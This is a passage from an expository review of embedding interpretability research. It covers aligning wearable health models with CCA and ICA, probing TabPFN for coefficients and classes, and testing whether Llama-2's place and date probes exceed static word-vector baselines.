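where each row of H₁ and H₂ is the same person's embedding in the two models. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. CCA needs to know which embeddings belong to the same person, but it uses no health labels.

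The two-property example shows the difference. The first model computed (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) from age a and blood pressure b, and the weights (0.6, −0.8) recovered age. Suppose a second model has no information on blood pressure, and mixes age with an unrelated property c:

(0.8a − 0.6c, 0.6a + 0.8c).

If we apply the first model's age weights to this embedding, we get 0.48a − 0.36c − 0.48a − 0.64c = −c. The age terms cancel, so the probe can't predict age better than chance. CCA finds the weights (0.6, −0.8) for the first model and (0.8, 0.6) for the second, which both give exactly a. With only two dimensions, swapping the second model's dimensions and flipping a sign would also work. With 256 dimensions and many mixed properties, reordering usually can't undo the mixing.

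The last option is to choose new axes within each model before comparing. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which people vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent of one another, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

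Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, explain how ICA does this. It first rescales the principal components so that each has a variance of 1, giving a matrix Z, and then looks for a rotation R such that the columns of

S = ZR

are as far from a bell curve as possible. This works because adding independent quantities together tends to produce something closer to a bell curve, so the least bell-shaped directions are likely to be the unmixed ones.

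In the two-property example, every direction has a variance of 1, so PCA cannot single out the age direction, but ICA may be able to. If ages and blood pressures are both spread evenly over a range, each has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, while the two mixed dimensions are at about −0.65, closer to the bell curve's value of 0. ICA would therefore rotate the dimensions back to age and blood pressure without using any recorded ages. If both properties followed bell curves, the data would have the same distribution after any rotation, and ICA would fail.

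Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to word embeddings and found axes that people could name. The word "ferrari", for example, scored high on an axis for cars and on one for Italian things. When they ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, the axes matched one to one far more clearly than principal components did. ICA's results are sensitive to the number of components extracted. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, got clear signals from text embeddings with 32 or 64 components, but with more components they either found no signal or the algorithm didn't converge. They attribute this to their small, uniform datasets, which had at most 5,000 text pairs. Katuwal and colleagues extract all 256 components, though from about 24,000 people.

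### Moving a classifier from one model to another

To test whether the shared directions carry health information, Katuwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression on one model's embeddings and applied it, unchanged, to another's. With the raw dimensions in their original order, the AUC was about 0.50, the same as guessing. The table gives results after alignment, averaged over the six train-test pairings of the three models. "Sparse CCA" adds a penalty that sets some weights to zero, and its column shows results for the lightest penalty they tried.

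| Target | Same model | Raw dimensions, matched | Independent components, matched | Principal components, plain CCA | Principal components, sparse CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Age 18–39 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Age 60 and over | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| BMI 25–30 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| BMI 30 and over | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
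| Heart disease group | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Mental health group | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Kidney, liver and urinary group | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mean of eight illness groups | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Mean of seven blood types | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Katuwal and colleagues summarise their best results as 0.71 to 0.83 for illnesses, 0.88 to 1.00 for age, sex and body mass, and about 0.56 for blood type. Only sparse CCA, applied to principal components, comes close to those ranges, though it reaches only 0.76 for the BMI band from 25 to 30. Plain CCA is hardly better than matching raw dimensions for the illnesses, and it is worse for several age and body-mass bands.

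A very light penalty should barely change the result, but here it raises the mean for illnesses from 0.68 to 0.77, and the paper doesn't explain why. The usual algorithm for sparse CCA also simplifies the constraints used in plain CCA, so the two columns may differ in more than the penalty.

The paper's main measure, retention, makes transfer look better than it is. Retention is the AUC after transfer divided by the AUC within the same model. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a classifier that has lost all its information still scores 64% retention if the AUC within the same model was 0.78. If we count only the part above 0.5, plain CCA keeps about 62% of the illness signal, compared with about 87% by the paper's measure. Sparse CCA does well by either measure, keeping about 94% of the part above 0.5.

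That last result is good evidence for shared directions. The alignment used no labels, yet weights fitted to detect heart disease or old age in one model worked almost as well in another. They transferred about equally well whichever of the two models they were fitted on. Embeddings from both models for about 7,500 people were enough to keep at least 95% of the AUC for every illness group.

Motion and pulse embeddings agree much less for single minutes than when they are averaged for each person. In the 2024 work, Abbaspourazad and colleagues shifted, rotated and scaled a motion transformer's embeddings to fit those of a pulse transformer. They then used each motion recording to search about 19,000 pulse recordings for the one made at the same moment. The nearest embedding was the right one 0.18% of the time, against 0.01% by chance, and the right one ranked 2,809th on average. Each person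 supplied only about 19 recordings, so the search usually didn't find even the right person. CCA is more flexible than a rotation because it can concentrate on the directions that agree, and averaging over many minutes removes much of the difference between the embeddings.

### How much do the original axes matter?

The raw dimensions did better after matching than in their given order, with a mean of 0.67 on the illnesses. The ten best-matched pairs between the convolutional pulse model and the motion model had correlations of about 0.56. Chance can't explain correlations this high, because with 24,000 people the best of 256 unrelated dimensions would typically reach only about 0.02.

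But the matches don't show that the axes are special. If age contributes a little to most dimensions in both models, almost any dimension or random direction in one will correlate with some dimension of the other. To test whether the axes are special, Katuwal and colleagues would have had to rotate one model's embeddings at random and match again. If the rotated axes matched just as well, the original ones would have no special status.

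de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran this control on 12 language models. For each dimension in one model they found the most correlated dimension in another, using one set of sentences, and measured the correlation on other sentences. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also tracked linguistic properties slightly better than rotated ones did, though far less well than the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find.

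Most of this preference for the original axes developed during training. In copies of Pythia, it averaged 0.003 before training, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. This fits the earlier evidence that the training algorithm Adam singles out some axes. Apple also trained its 2023 pulse model with Adam, so a slight preference in that model would not be surprising.

Results from image networks conflict on the same question. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of separately trained networks align better than chance. But in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, except when the networks were very narrow. The different baselines may explain some of the conflict, because untrained networks can already resemble each other.

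A given dimension number doesn't mean the same thing across the wearable models, and the partial success of matching may come largely from properties spread over many dimensions. A few dimensions could still track a property unusually well, but the transfer results can't settle this because every classifier combined all the dimensions.

### What single components track

Katuwal and colleagues looked at components one at a time by scoring how differently each behaves in people with and without a property. They first standardised the component's values, then measured the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two groups,

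W₁ = ∫ |F₁(z) − F₀(z)| dz,

where F₁(z) is the share of people with the property whose value is at most z, and F₀(z) is the same share among people without it. When the groups are equal in size, this amounts to sorting both, pairing them off in order and averaging the gaps. Suppose three ill people have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 2.1, and three healthy people −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The gaps are 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, so the distance is 1.0 standard deviation.

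Each component then has a list of distances w, one for each of T targets. The selectivity index rewards a list that is both large and concentrated on few targets:

SI = H(w) × ‖w‖₁, with H(w) = (√T − ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂) / (√T − 1).

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the distances and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if all but one of the distances are zero and 0 if they are all equal. With four targets, the list (0.8, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.8 and the list (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) scores 0, although both add up to 0.8.

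On a heatmap of these distances, raw dimensions show weak links to many targets. Independent components are more selective, with most cells near zero and a few components responding strongly to particular targets. Heart disease, irregular heartbeat and vascular disease tend to share components, as expected of related illnesses. One component, S7, responds most to sleep problems and is the strongest in the motion model. Katuwal and colleagues suggest that sleep patterns affect motion directly. But the watch made these recordings while people were nearly still, and the sleep-problems label covers sleep apnoea and sleeping pills. S7 could equally reflect breathing, a drug's effect on the heart, or the higher body weight that often accompanies apnoea.

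W₁ also stays above zero even when a property has no effect, as Katuwal and colleagues acknowledge, because two groups drawn from the same population never have identical values. It averages about 0.17 for a group of 60 people drawn at random from a bell-shaped population, and about 0.05 for a group of 600. Rare properties, such as being underweight, therefore tend to score higher than common ones with the same effect. As a check, Katuwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with Cohen's d, the difference between group means in standard deviations. Cohen's d averages zero when there is no effect, but they used its absolute value, which averages about 0.10 for a random group of 60. The check therefore reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Still, blood type scores low throughout, even though some types are rare, so the bias is unlikely to explain the strongest components.

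It matters more for Katuwal and colleagues' comparison of the pulse and motion transformers. They compared the lists of distances for matched components using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same proportions. The median was 0.89 for independent components and 0.84 for raw dimensions, which they take as evidence of shared meaning. But every distance is positive, and the rare groups raise the same entries in every list, so even unrelated components would have similar lists. Without a figure for randomly paired components, it is unclear how much of the 0.89 reflects shared meaning.

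### Illness, demographics and blood type

The embeddings contain information about age, sex and body mass, which are all related to illness, so a classifier for heart disease might only be detecting older, heavier men. Katuwal and colleagues tested this with a baseline that predicts each illness group from age, sex and BMI alone. The transferred classifiers beat the baseline for all eight groups, so the embeddings contain information about illness beyond these three variables.

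How much they add varies by condition. The 2023 work of Abbaspourazad and colleagues gives separate figures for dozens of conditions and medicines, with a stronger baseline that also includes ethnicity and heart rate:

| Self-reported property | Pulse embedding, AUC | Baseline, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant use | 0.837 | 0.658 |
| Smoking | 0.853 | 0.704 |
| Beta-blocker use | 0.801 | 0.685 |
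| Depression | 0.756 | 0.673 |
| Artery disease | 0.889 | 0.880 |
| Arthritis | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| Cancer | 0.799 | 0.802 |

Artery disease has the highest AUC in the table, but the baseline alone achieves almost the same AUC. For cancer and arthritis, the embedding adds almost nothing to the baseline. A stricter test would compare ill and healthy people of the same age and sex.

The embedding gains most on drugs and smoking. This affects how we interpret the illness groups, because Katuwal and colleagues count people as positive for heart disease if they take beta-blockers, and as positive for mental illness if they take antidepressants. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and some antidepressants also affect it, so a direction that predicts the "mental health" label may reflect a medicine's effect on the pulse. The labels also come from participants' survey answers, which adds errors.

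The other argument against the demographic explanation, that the embeddings don't predict blood type, is less convincing. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid negative control in medical research. The control must have no causal link to what is being studied and must be open to the same biases as the result it is meant to check. Blood type plausibly meets the first condition. But it has little to do with age, sex or body mass, so the embeddings would fail to predict it even if every illness prediction came from demographics.

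The blood type control tests whether the procedure finds signal where there is none, much as shuffled labels do, and the procedure passes. A control for demographic bias would have to vary with age and sex without affecting the heart. A good candidate would be whether someone's first name was fashionable in the 1950s. A probe could probably predict this well above chance, and its score would show how accurate a prediction can be from demographics alone.

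The same model also predicts blood type slightly better than chance, at 0.58 for both B positive and O positive. Blood types differ in frequency between ethnic groups, and skin tone can affect optical sensors, so this result may weakly reflect ancestry. Katuwal and colleagues did not include ethnicity in their baseline.

All three models were also trained on data from the same 172,000 people. If older participants in this group tend to have certain illnesses or wear their watches differently, every model could learn the same association. Katuwal and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with models trained on separate populations. They used only linear methods and leave tools such as sparse autoencoders for future work.

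They did not test whether the model uses this information either. Apple's transformers learned by filling in hidden stretches of a recording, so researchers could test this by shifting the embedding along the age direction and checking whether the reconstructed pulse takes on the shape of an older person's.

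## Known quantities inside the tabular model TabPFN

In the wearable study, the illness labels came from surveys, and nobody knew exactly which properties of a person had shaped a recording. Researchers can avoid both problems by generating a table from a formula, because they then know every quantity in the calculation exactly and can probe a model's embeddings for each one. In 2026, researchers did this with TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables.

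### How TabPFN makes a prediction

Suppose a hospital has a table of 520 patients with their ages and blood pressures, and knows whether 500 of them had a stroke. An ordinary statistical model would first have to learn its weights from the 500 labelled rows. TabPFN takes all 520 rows as a single input and predicts the 20 missing labels in one pass without changing its weights, so "fitting" it to a table only means supplying the labelled rows. Its developers trained it beforehand on many synthetic tables so that it could infer the relationship in a new table from those rows.

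Most of the studies examine version 2, TabPFNv2. It has 12 layers and 7.24 million weights, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Each row is split into several tokens, which hold its columns and its label, and each token has an embedding of 192 numbers. Unlabelled rows get a placeholder label. In every layer, one attention step passes information between rows and another passes it between the columns of a row. After the last layer, a small output network turns the placeholder's embedding into the prediction.

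### Probing for coefficients and products

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, generated data from two formulas. The first was z = αx + βy, where x and y are columns and z is the label. The coefficients α and β do not appear in any cell, and a model could predict z without representing them, for example by averaging the labels of similar rows. The second, z = a·b + c, let them look for the intermediate value a·b.

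To probe for the coefficients, the researchers combined many datasets with different values of α and β into one table. They added a "switch" column whose value identified each row's pair of coefficients. They then ran TabPFNv2 and trained a linear probe on the embeddings of held-out rows, excluding the switch column's token.

| Quantity | Tokens given to the probe | Layer where it becomes linearly readable |
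|---|---|---|
| Coefficients α and β | All of a row's tokens except the switch | 6 |
| Product a·b | All of a row's tokens | 6 |
| Answer z | Answer token only | 5 |
| Inputs a, b and c, and the product a·b | Answer token only | 5 |

The paper plots R² for each layer but doesn't list the values. In the plots, R² is high from the layers in the table onwards and falls at the last layer.

If a, b and c are independent and average zero, the product a·b is uncorrelated with each of them, so a linear probe on the raw columns would have an R² of zero. To produce the result for a·b, the model's layers must have made the product linearly readable. The study did not compare the model with a copy that has random weights, so it is unclear how much of this depends on training.

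Gupta, Sethi and Kumar conclude that TabPFN follows the order of operations, computing the product a·b first and then adding c to get the answer z. Their evidence is weak, because a·b equals z − c. If a probe can recover z along a direction w₁ and c along a direction w₂, then w₁ − w₂ automatically gives the product. The answer was also readable no later than the product. To show the order of the steps, they would need to find the product in an earlier layer than the answer, or change the product inside the model and check that the answer changes by the same amount.

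They also found that adding hidden layers to the probes lowered R², which they take as evidence that the quantities are encoded linearly. But a network with hidden layers can approximate any linear function, so the lower score more likely reflects overfitting or difficulty training the probe.

### Moving a probe to another table

Before trying the combined table, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar ran TabPFN separately on many tables, each with its own α and β, and trained one probe on the embeddings from all of them. This probe did poorly even on its training data. They conclude that TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently in each table, so no fixed direction represents "the coefficient of x". In the wearable study, the axes differed between separately trained models, whereas here the weights are identical and only the table changes.

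The two attempts also differed in other ways, so the failure is not a clean test of this conclusion. In the first attempt, the probe received the embeddings of a whole table joined end to end, so the weights it learned for row 17 had to work for row 17 of every table, even though the values of x and y in that row differed between tables. In the second, it received one row at a time.

Scaling may also have contributed. TabPFN normalises the columns of each table. If the labels are normalised too, z = x + 2y and z = 2x + 4y become the same problem, and no probe could distinguish α = 1 from α = 2. A cleaner test would use coefficients that remain distinguishable after scaling, fit a single-row probe on some tables and apply it unchanged to others.

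The probe's success within the combined table is also ambiguous. Attention can copy the switch value into the other columns' embeddings, so the probe may have learned to recognise each coefficient pair and reproduce its values. Hewitt and Liang's probes memorised random word tags in much the same way. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar themselves think the probe probably relied on signatures that identify the original datasets. Holding out whole coefficient pairs from training would test this. If the probe could still predict α for those pairs, the direction would measure the coefficient, at least within that table.

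*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a later intervention study that Kumar also co-wrote, supports the same conclusion as the failed transfer. The researchers used the formula a·b + c with a later version of the model, TabPFN-2.5, and tried activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's embeddings while it runs. Directions computed from one part of the data barely reduced the error on the rest, wherever in the model the researchers added them. They attribute this to TabPFN working out a table's relationships through attention, which depends on the rows supplied, rather than through fixed directions. The result is preliminary because it covers a single task. Error reduction is also an indirect measure, since the use claim predicts a particular change in the output.

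A direction found on one medical table therefore may not represent the same quantity on another. Normalisation alone can make a probe give wrong values on a new table. Suppose the average age is 40 in one table and 70 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 years in both. A 60-year-old patient enters the model as +2 in the first table and −1 in the second. A probe fitted on the first table might learn to multiply the value along its direction by 10 and add 40. In the second table, it would predict an age of 30 for the same patient, even if the age direction had not changed.

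If the age direction moves between tables, the old probe weights could track blood pressure instead, or a mixture of properties that has no name. Column order can also matter, because TabPFNv2 adds a vector to each group of columns to tell them apart. Biloš and colleagues report that reordering columns can change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points in models that mark column position. A researcher therefore has to refit and recheck an age probe on each new table. Alternatively, the researcher could run the same unlabelled patients through the model with each table and align the two sets of embeddings, as Katuwal and colleagues did for the wearable models.

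### Directions that stay the same

Some directions must be shared between tables, because TabPFN applies the same output network to all of them, and by the last layer the predicted label must be in a form that this network can convert. These shared directions represent a role, "the label of this row", rather than a named property, so they stand for blood pressure in one table and stroke in another, depending on which is the label. The Othello model similarly represented "my stone" and "your stone" instead of black and white.

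A decoder can also recover how columns relate to one another in new tables. In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), researchers trained a decoder on TabPFNv2's frozen embeddings to predict which columns of a synthetic table cause which others. On 500 test datasets, its AUC came close to that of AVICI, a model built for this task. Embeddings from layers 4 to 6 worked best, and the trained model's embeddings worked better than those from a copy with random weights. But the decoder had 3.6 million trainable weights and its own attention layers, and its design affected performance about as much as the choice of embeddings did. The result shows that a flexible decoder can work across tables, which is compatible with the failure of a linear probe.

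*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) finds that, from layer 4 of TabPFNv2, the label token's attention weights on a group of columns reliably indicate whether those columns directly cause the label. This supports the idea that attention carries much of the information about a table's structure.

### The depth at which classes become readable

Real tables have no known formula, but researchers can still test at which layer a probe can predict a row's class, such as stroke or no stroke. Biloš and colleagues compared three models, TabPFNv2, Mitra and TabICLv2, on 49 classification datasets. TabPFNv2 and Mitra both have separate tokens for the cells of a row, but Mitra does not mark the columns' positions. TabICLv2 compresses each row into one vector, then passes these vectors through 12 main layers. The three models have similar overall accuracies, between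 0.854 and 0.864.

Their probe results differ much more. In TabPFNv2, probe accuracy jumps from 0.467 at layer 8 to 0.780 at layer 9, counting from layer 0. Mitra has a similar late jump. In TabICLv2, a linear probe already reaches 0.812 on the compressed row vectors, before the main layers.

The jump in TabPFNv2 coincides with a change in its attention. At layer 9, each unlabelled row attends mostly to a few labelled rows, and the model's prediction resembles a vote among them, weighted by attention. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third rows are stroke patients, the vote gives a stroke probability of 0.8. Across the datasets, these votes had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own probabilities. When Biloš and colleagues made the layer-9 attention weights equal, accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488, about the same as always guessing the most common class.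 The model's output depends on this attention pattern, but the experiment does not test the direction that the probe found.

The jump also does not show that class information is missing before layer 9. Always guessing the most common class gives about 0.50 accuracy, but the probe scored 0.467 at layer 8 and 0.287 at layer 2. A probe that does worse than this baseline has usually learned a pattern that doesn't hold for the test rows.

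A likely reason for the low scores is that Biloš and colleagues trained the probe on labelled rows, whose embeddings contain their labels. According to the paper's main description, they then tested it on unlabelled rows. The probe could have learned to read the supplied label, but the embeddings of unlabelled rows contain no label information until attention copies it from other rows. An appendix instead describes testing on held-out labelled rows, which would make the low scores harder to explain.

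Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) avoided this problem in *Is One Layer Enough?* by training their probes only on unlabelled rows. They also used synthetic tables to adapt a separate copy of the output network to each layer of six models, including TabPFNv2. These copies made good predictions from early layers, where the original output network did much worse. The regression results fit this pattern, since Gupta, Sethi and Kumar's linear probe could recover the answer at layer 5, but TabPFN's own output network could do so only around layer 8. The late jump in TabPFNv2 is therefore probably a change in how the model encodes the class, not the first appearance of the information.

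Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, studied a newer model, TabPFN-3, which has 24 main layers. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer on half of the unlabelled rows and tested it on the other half, so the scores did not depend on the model's own output layer. Averaged over 72 datasets, probe accuracy was 0.822 at layer 2 and 0.856 at layer 23, with no sudden rise in the late layers. Applying the model's own output layer at the same depths gave accuracies of 0.804 and 0.874. Later layers therefore improve the prediction, but most of the class information is already linearly readable at layer 2.

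This comparison can't separate the probe's effect from the model's. Like TabICLv2, TabPFN-3 compresses each row into one vector before its main layers, which could also make the classes readable early.

Probing results also depend on which vector is probed. On 105 datasets with more than two classes, Gong and colleagues probed the output of TabPFN-3's attention step instead of the full row embedding. Accuracy *fell* with depth, from 0.718 at layer 2 to 0.600 at layer 23, and it declined on 101 of the datasets.

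## Places and dates in Llama-2, compared with word statistics

The TabPFN probes tested for quantities that can be derived from the numbers in a table. A language model given the words "Caspian Sea" receives no coordinates, so if a probe can read the latitude from the embedding, the information must come from training on text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested this on tens of thousands of names and concluded that language models learn more than correlations between words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated two of the tests with static word embeddings, which contain only such correlations, and recovered much of the same information.

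### Coordinates and years from names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six datasets of names with known locations or dates. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, and saved the embedding of the name's last token at every layer. They fitted ridge regressions to predict the coordinates or date from these embeddings. The table gives R² on held-out names for the smallest and largest models, with 7 and 70 billion weights, at 60% of their depth.

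| Names | Number | Property | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
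| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The probes' R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones. For places worldwide in the largest model, they reached 0.926, compared with 0.911 for linear probes. Asking for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

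The paper presents these results as evidence that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". High R² is only part of that evidence. The models were trained only to predict the next token, yet the larger ones gave more accurate maps. Probes fitted without one kind of entity could usually still locate it, so a lake's latitude seems to lie along much the same direction as a city's. Some single neurons also align with the directions the probes found. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that these directions belong to a fuller causal model of the world, which the language model uses for inference.

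Soon after the paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted its measurements but rejected its conclusion in *muddles about models*. He argued that something can correlate with space or time without being a causal, semantic model of it. He offered no test of this objection, but a baseline can provide one by measuring how much of the correlation is available from word statistics alone.

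### The same names as averages of word vectors

A word's static embedding depends on which words tend to appear near it. "Lisbon" and "Porto" get similar vectors because both appear near words like "Portuguese". Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The vectors came from three public collections (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText) and had 300 numbers per word. No network processes the name, and averaging discards the order of its words.

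The comparison uses two of the six datasets, places worldwide and historical figures, and keeps the original split between training and test names. Averaged static word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. On the same data, Barenholtz's probes of Llama-2-7B reached about 0.88 and 0.78, close to the published figures. The word vectors' R² was therefore between half and three quarters of Llama-2's.

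To find out how a probe can predict a place's location from word vectors, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are most similar to those of place names in one part of the world. Names from further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names from further west to American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue", and names from further south to "mozambican" and "dengue". The similarity between one of these words and a place name correlates with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, and a probe can combine many such correlations.

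Averaging can't distinguish two places or two people with the same name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. These entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The next table covers only these names, which are easier for every method. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders the places inside each country. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model.

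| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
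| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on places and as Llama-2 on years of death. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the entity vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large ones can offset much better precision elsewhere. Pythia probably places most names much more accurately but puts some in the wrong part of the world, perhaps because it confuses places with similar names. Llama-2's median error is less than a third of that of the entity vectors.

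The entity vectors also have the advantage of coming with the correct identity, which both language models must infer from the name. They were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names, and partly on the links between its articles. A link from a village's article to its county's is a deliberate record of where the village is, so these vectors contain more than word associations. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the identity is known, not as a fair competitor to the transformer.

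Averaging Llama-2's starting token vectors, before any attention, gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as the static embeddings. The rise to 0.88 and 0.78 therefore comes from processing in the layers. The success of the entity vectors suggests that some of this processing combines the tokens of a name and identifies what the name refers to.

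The probes do predict where places are and when people died, so the direction claim is unaffected. But vectors built from word associations also allow much of that prediction, which weakens the inference from accurate prediction to a world model. Barenholtz doesn't claim that language models lack world models. One could also reply that a static embedding has itself picked up some geography if a probe can draw a partial map from it, in which case "statistics" and "world model" are not really alternatives. The disagreement is then about whether the embeddings contain a map or only the labels from which a probe can draw one.

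Barenholtz used the same baseline to test published claims about pain and emotion. Averaged word vectors separated pain sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, and twelve emotions from one another with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Language models did better on several of the pain tests, and the baseline does not apply to experiments in which changing the embeddings changed a model's behaviour.

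### Sorting by country and ordering within it

Gurnee and Tegmark had already described how a probe could produce a map from a model that has none. Suppose the embedding contains a separate direction for each country, with a value cₖ of 1 if the place is in country k and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can then learn

predicted latitude = L₁c₁ + L₂c₂ + … ,

where Lₖ is the average latitude of country k. The predictions will be accurate, but the embedding contains only a list of countries. The probe has learned where the countries are from the coordinates in its training data.

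R² alone can't expose this. Take two invented countries with three towns each, and three sets of predicted latitudes:

| Town | True latitude | Country average | Order reversed within countries | Order right, countries confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North A | 44 | 42 | 40 | 29 |
| North B | 42 | 42 | 42 | 27 |
| North C | 40 | 42 | 44 | 25 |
| South A | 14 | 12 | 10 | 29 |
| South B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 27 |
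| South C | 10 | 12 | 14 | 25 |
| **R²** | | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| **Within-country correlation** | | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The last row gives the correlation between the true values and the predictions after subtracting each country's average from both. Predictions that give every town its country's average all become zero, and their correlation is counted as 0. The fourth column reverses the order of the towns within each country but still has an R² of 0.95, because almost all the variation in latitude is between countries. The last column has the towns in perfect order within each country and an R² near zero.

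In the real data, a place's country accounts for most of the variation in its coordinates. Barenholtz found that a simple predictor given only each place's true country reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Llama-2's R² of 0.88 is lower, so imperfect sorting by country could produce all of it. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe orders places only weakly, with correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude over all test places with a GloVe vector. These are still clearly higher than the correlations for Pythia (0.20 and 0.12) and GloVe (0.06 and 0.05).

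These correlations probably understate what the embeddings contain. Only 3% to 4% of the variance in coordinates lies within countries, so a ridge regression gains little by fitting it. Barenholtz removed from the embeddings everything that a country label could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's overall R² was about zero, as expected, but its within-country correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed everything that static vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's embeddings therefore contain a moderate amount of ordering within countries, and averaged word vectors do not account for most of it.

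But this ordering could also come from sorting places, only into smaller groups. About a quarter of the place names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe that recognises American states will order places within the United States. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found evidence of such groups in Llama-2-7B. Modell's method searches for the functions of position that a linear probe can predict best, rather than fixing latitude or longitude as the target. The best function scored higher than either coordinate, and after a rotation that concentrates each function on a small area, many of the functions picked out a single state. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly suspected that the model builds up a position from a hierarchy of reference points.

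The group test is less informative for the historical figures because their deaths span nearly 3,000 years, and a predictor given only the century has an R² that rounds to 1.00. No probe orders people well within a century, but differences that small are mostly too fine for the Llama-2 probe, whose median error is 95 years over all test figures with a GloVe vector. Placing someone in the right one of 29 centuries is most of what a timeline does, though Barenholtz describes it as coarse sorting. The important question is whether the embeddings put the centuries in order or the probe learns the order from its training data.

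### Leaving out countries, continents and periods

Leaving a whole group, such as all the places in one country, out of the probe's training is one way to test whether the embedding has only isolated labels for groups. If it has only an isolated label for Portugal, a probe trained without Portuguese places can't predict where they are. If Portuguese places have embeddings similar to Spanish ones, or lie along a general longitude direction, the probe should put them roughly in the right area.

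Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country, state or century left out at a time. They measured the proximity error, the share of predictions that land closer to a place's true position than the place's own prediction does. A perfect score is 0, and random predictions average 0.5. In the 70B model, the error for countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without the country, and the error for New York's boroughs rose from 0.262 to 0.433. The error for centuries hardly changed, rising from 0.115 to 0.119.

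The maps usually placed unseen countries at the wrong absolute position but in the right direction. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe learns to translate into latitude and longitude. They add that this evidence doesn't rule out a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders, such as "Mediterranean" or "Spanish-speaking".

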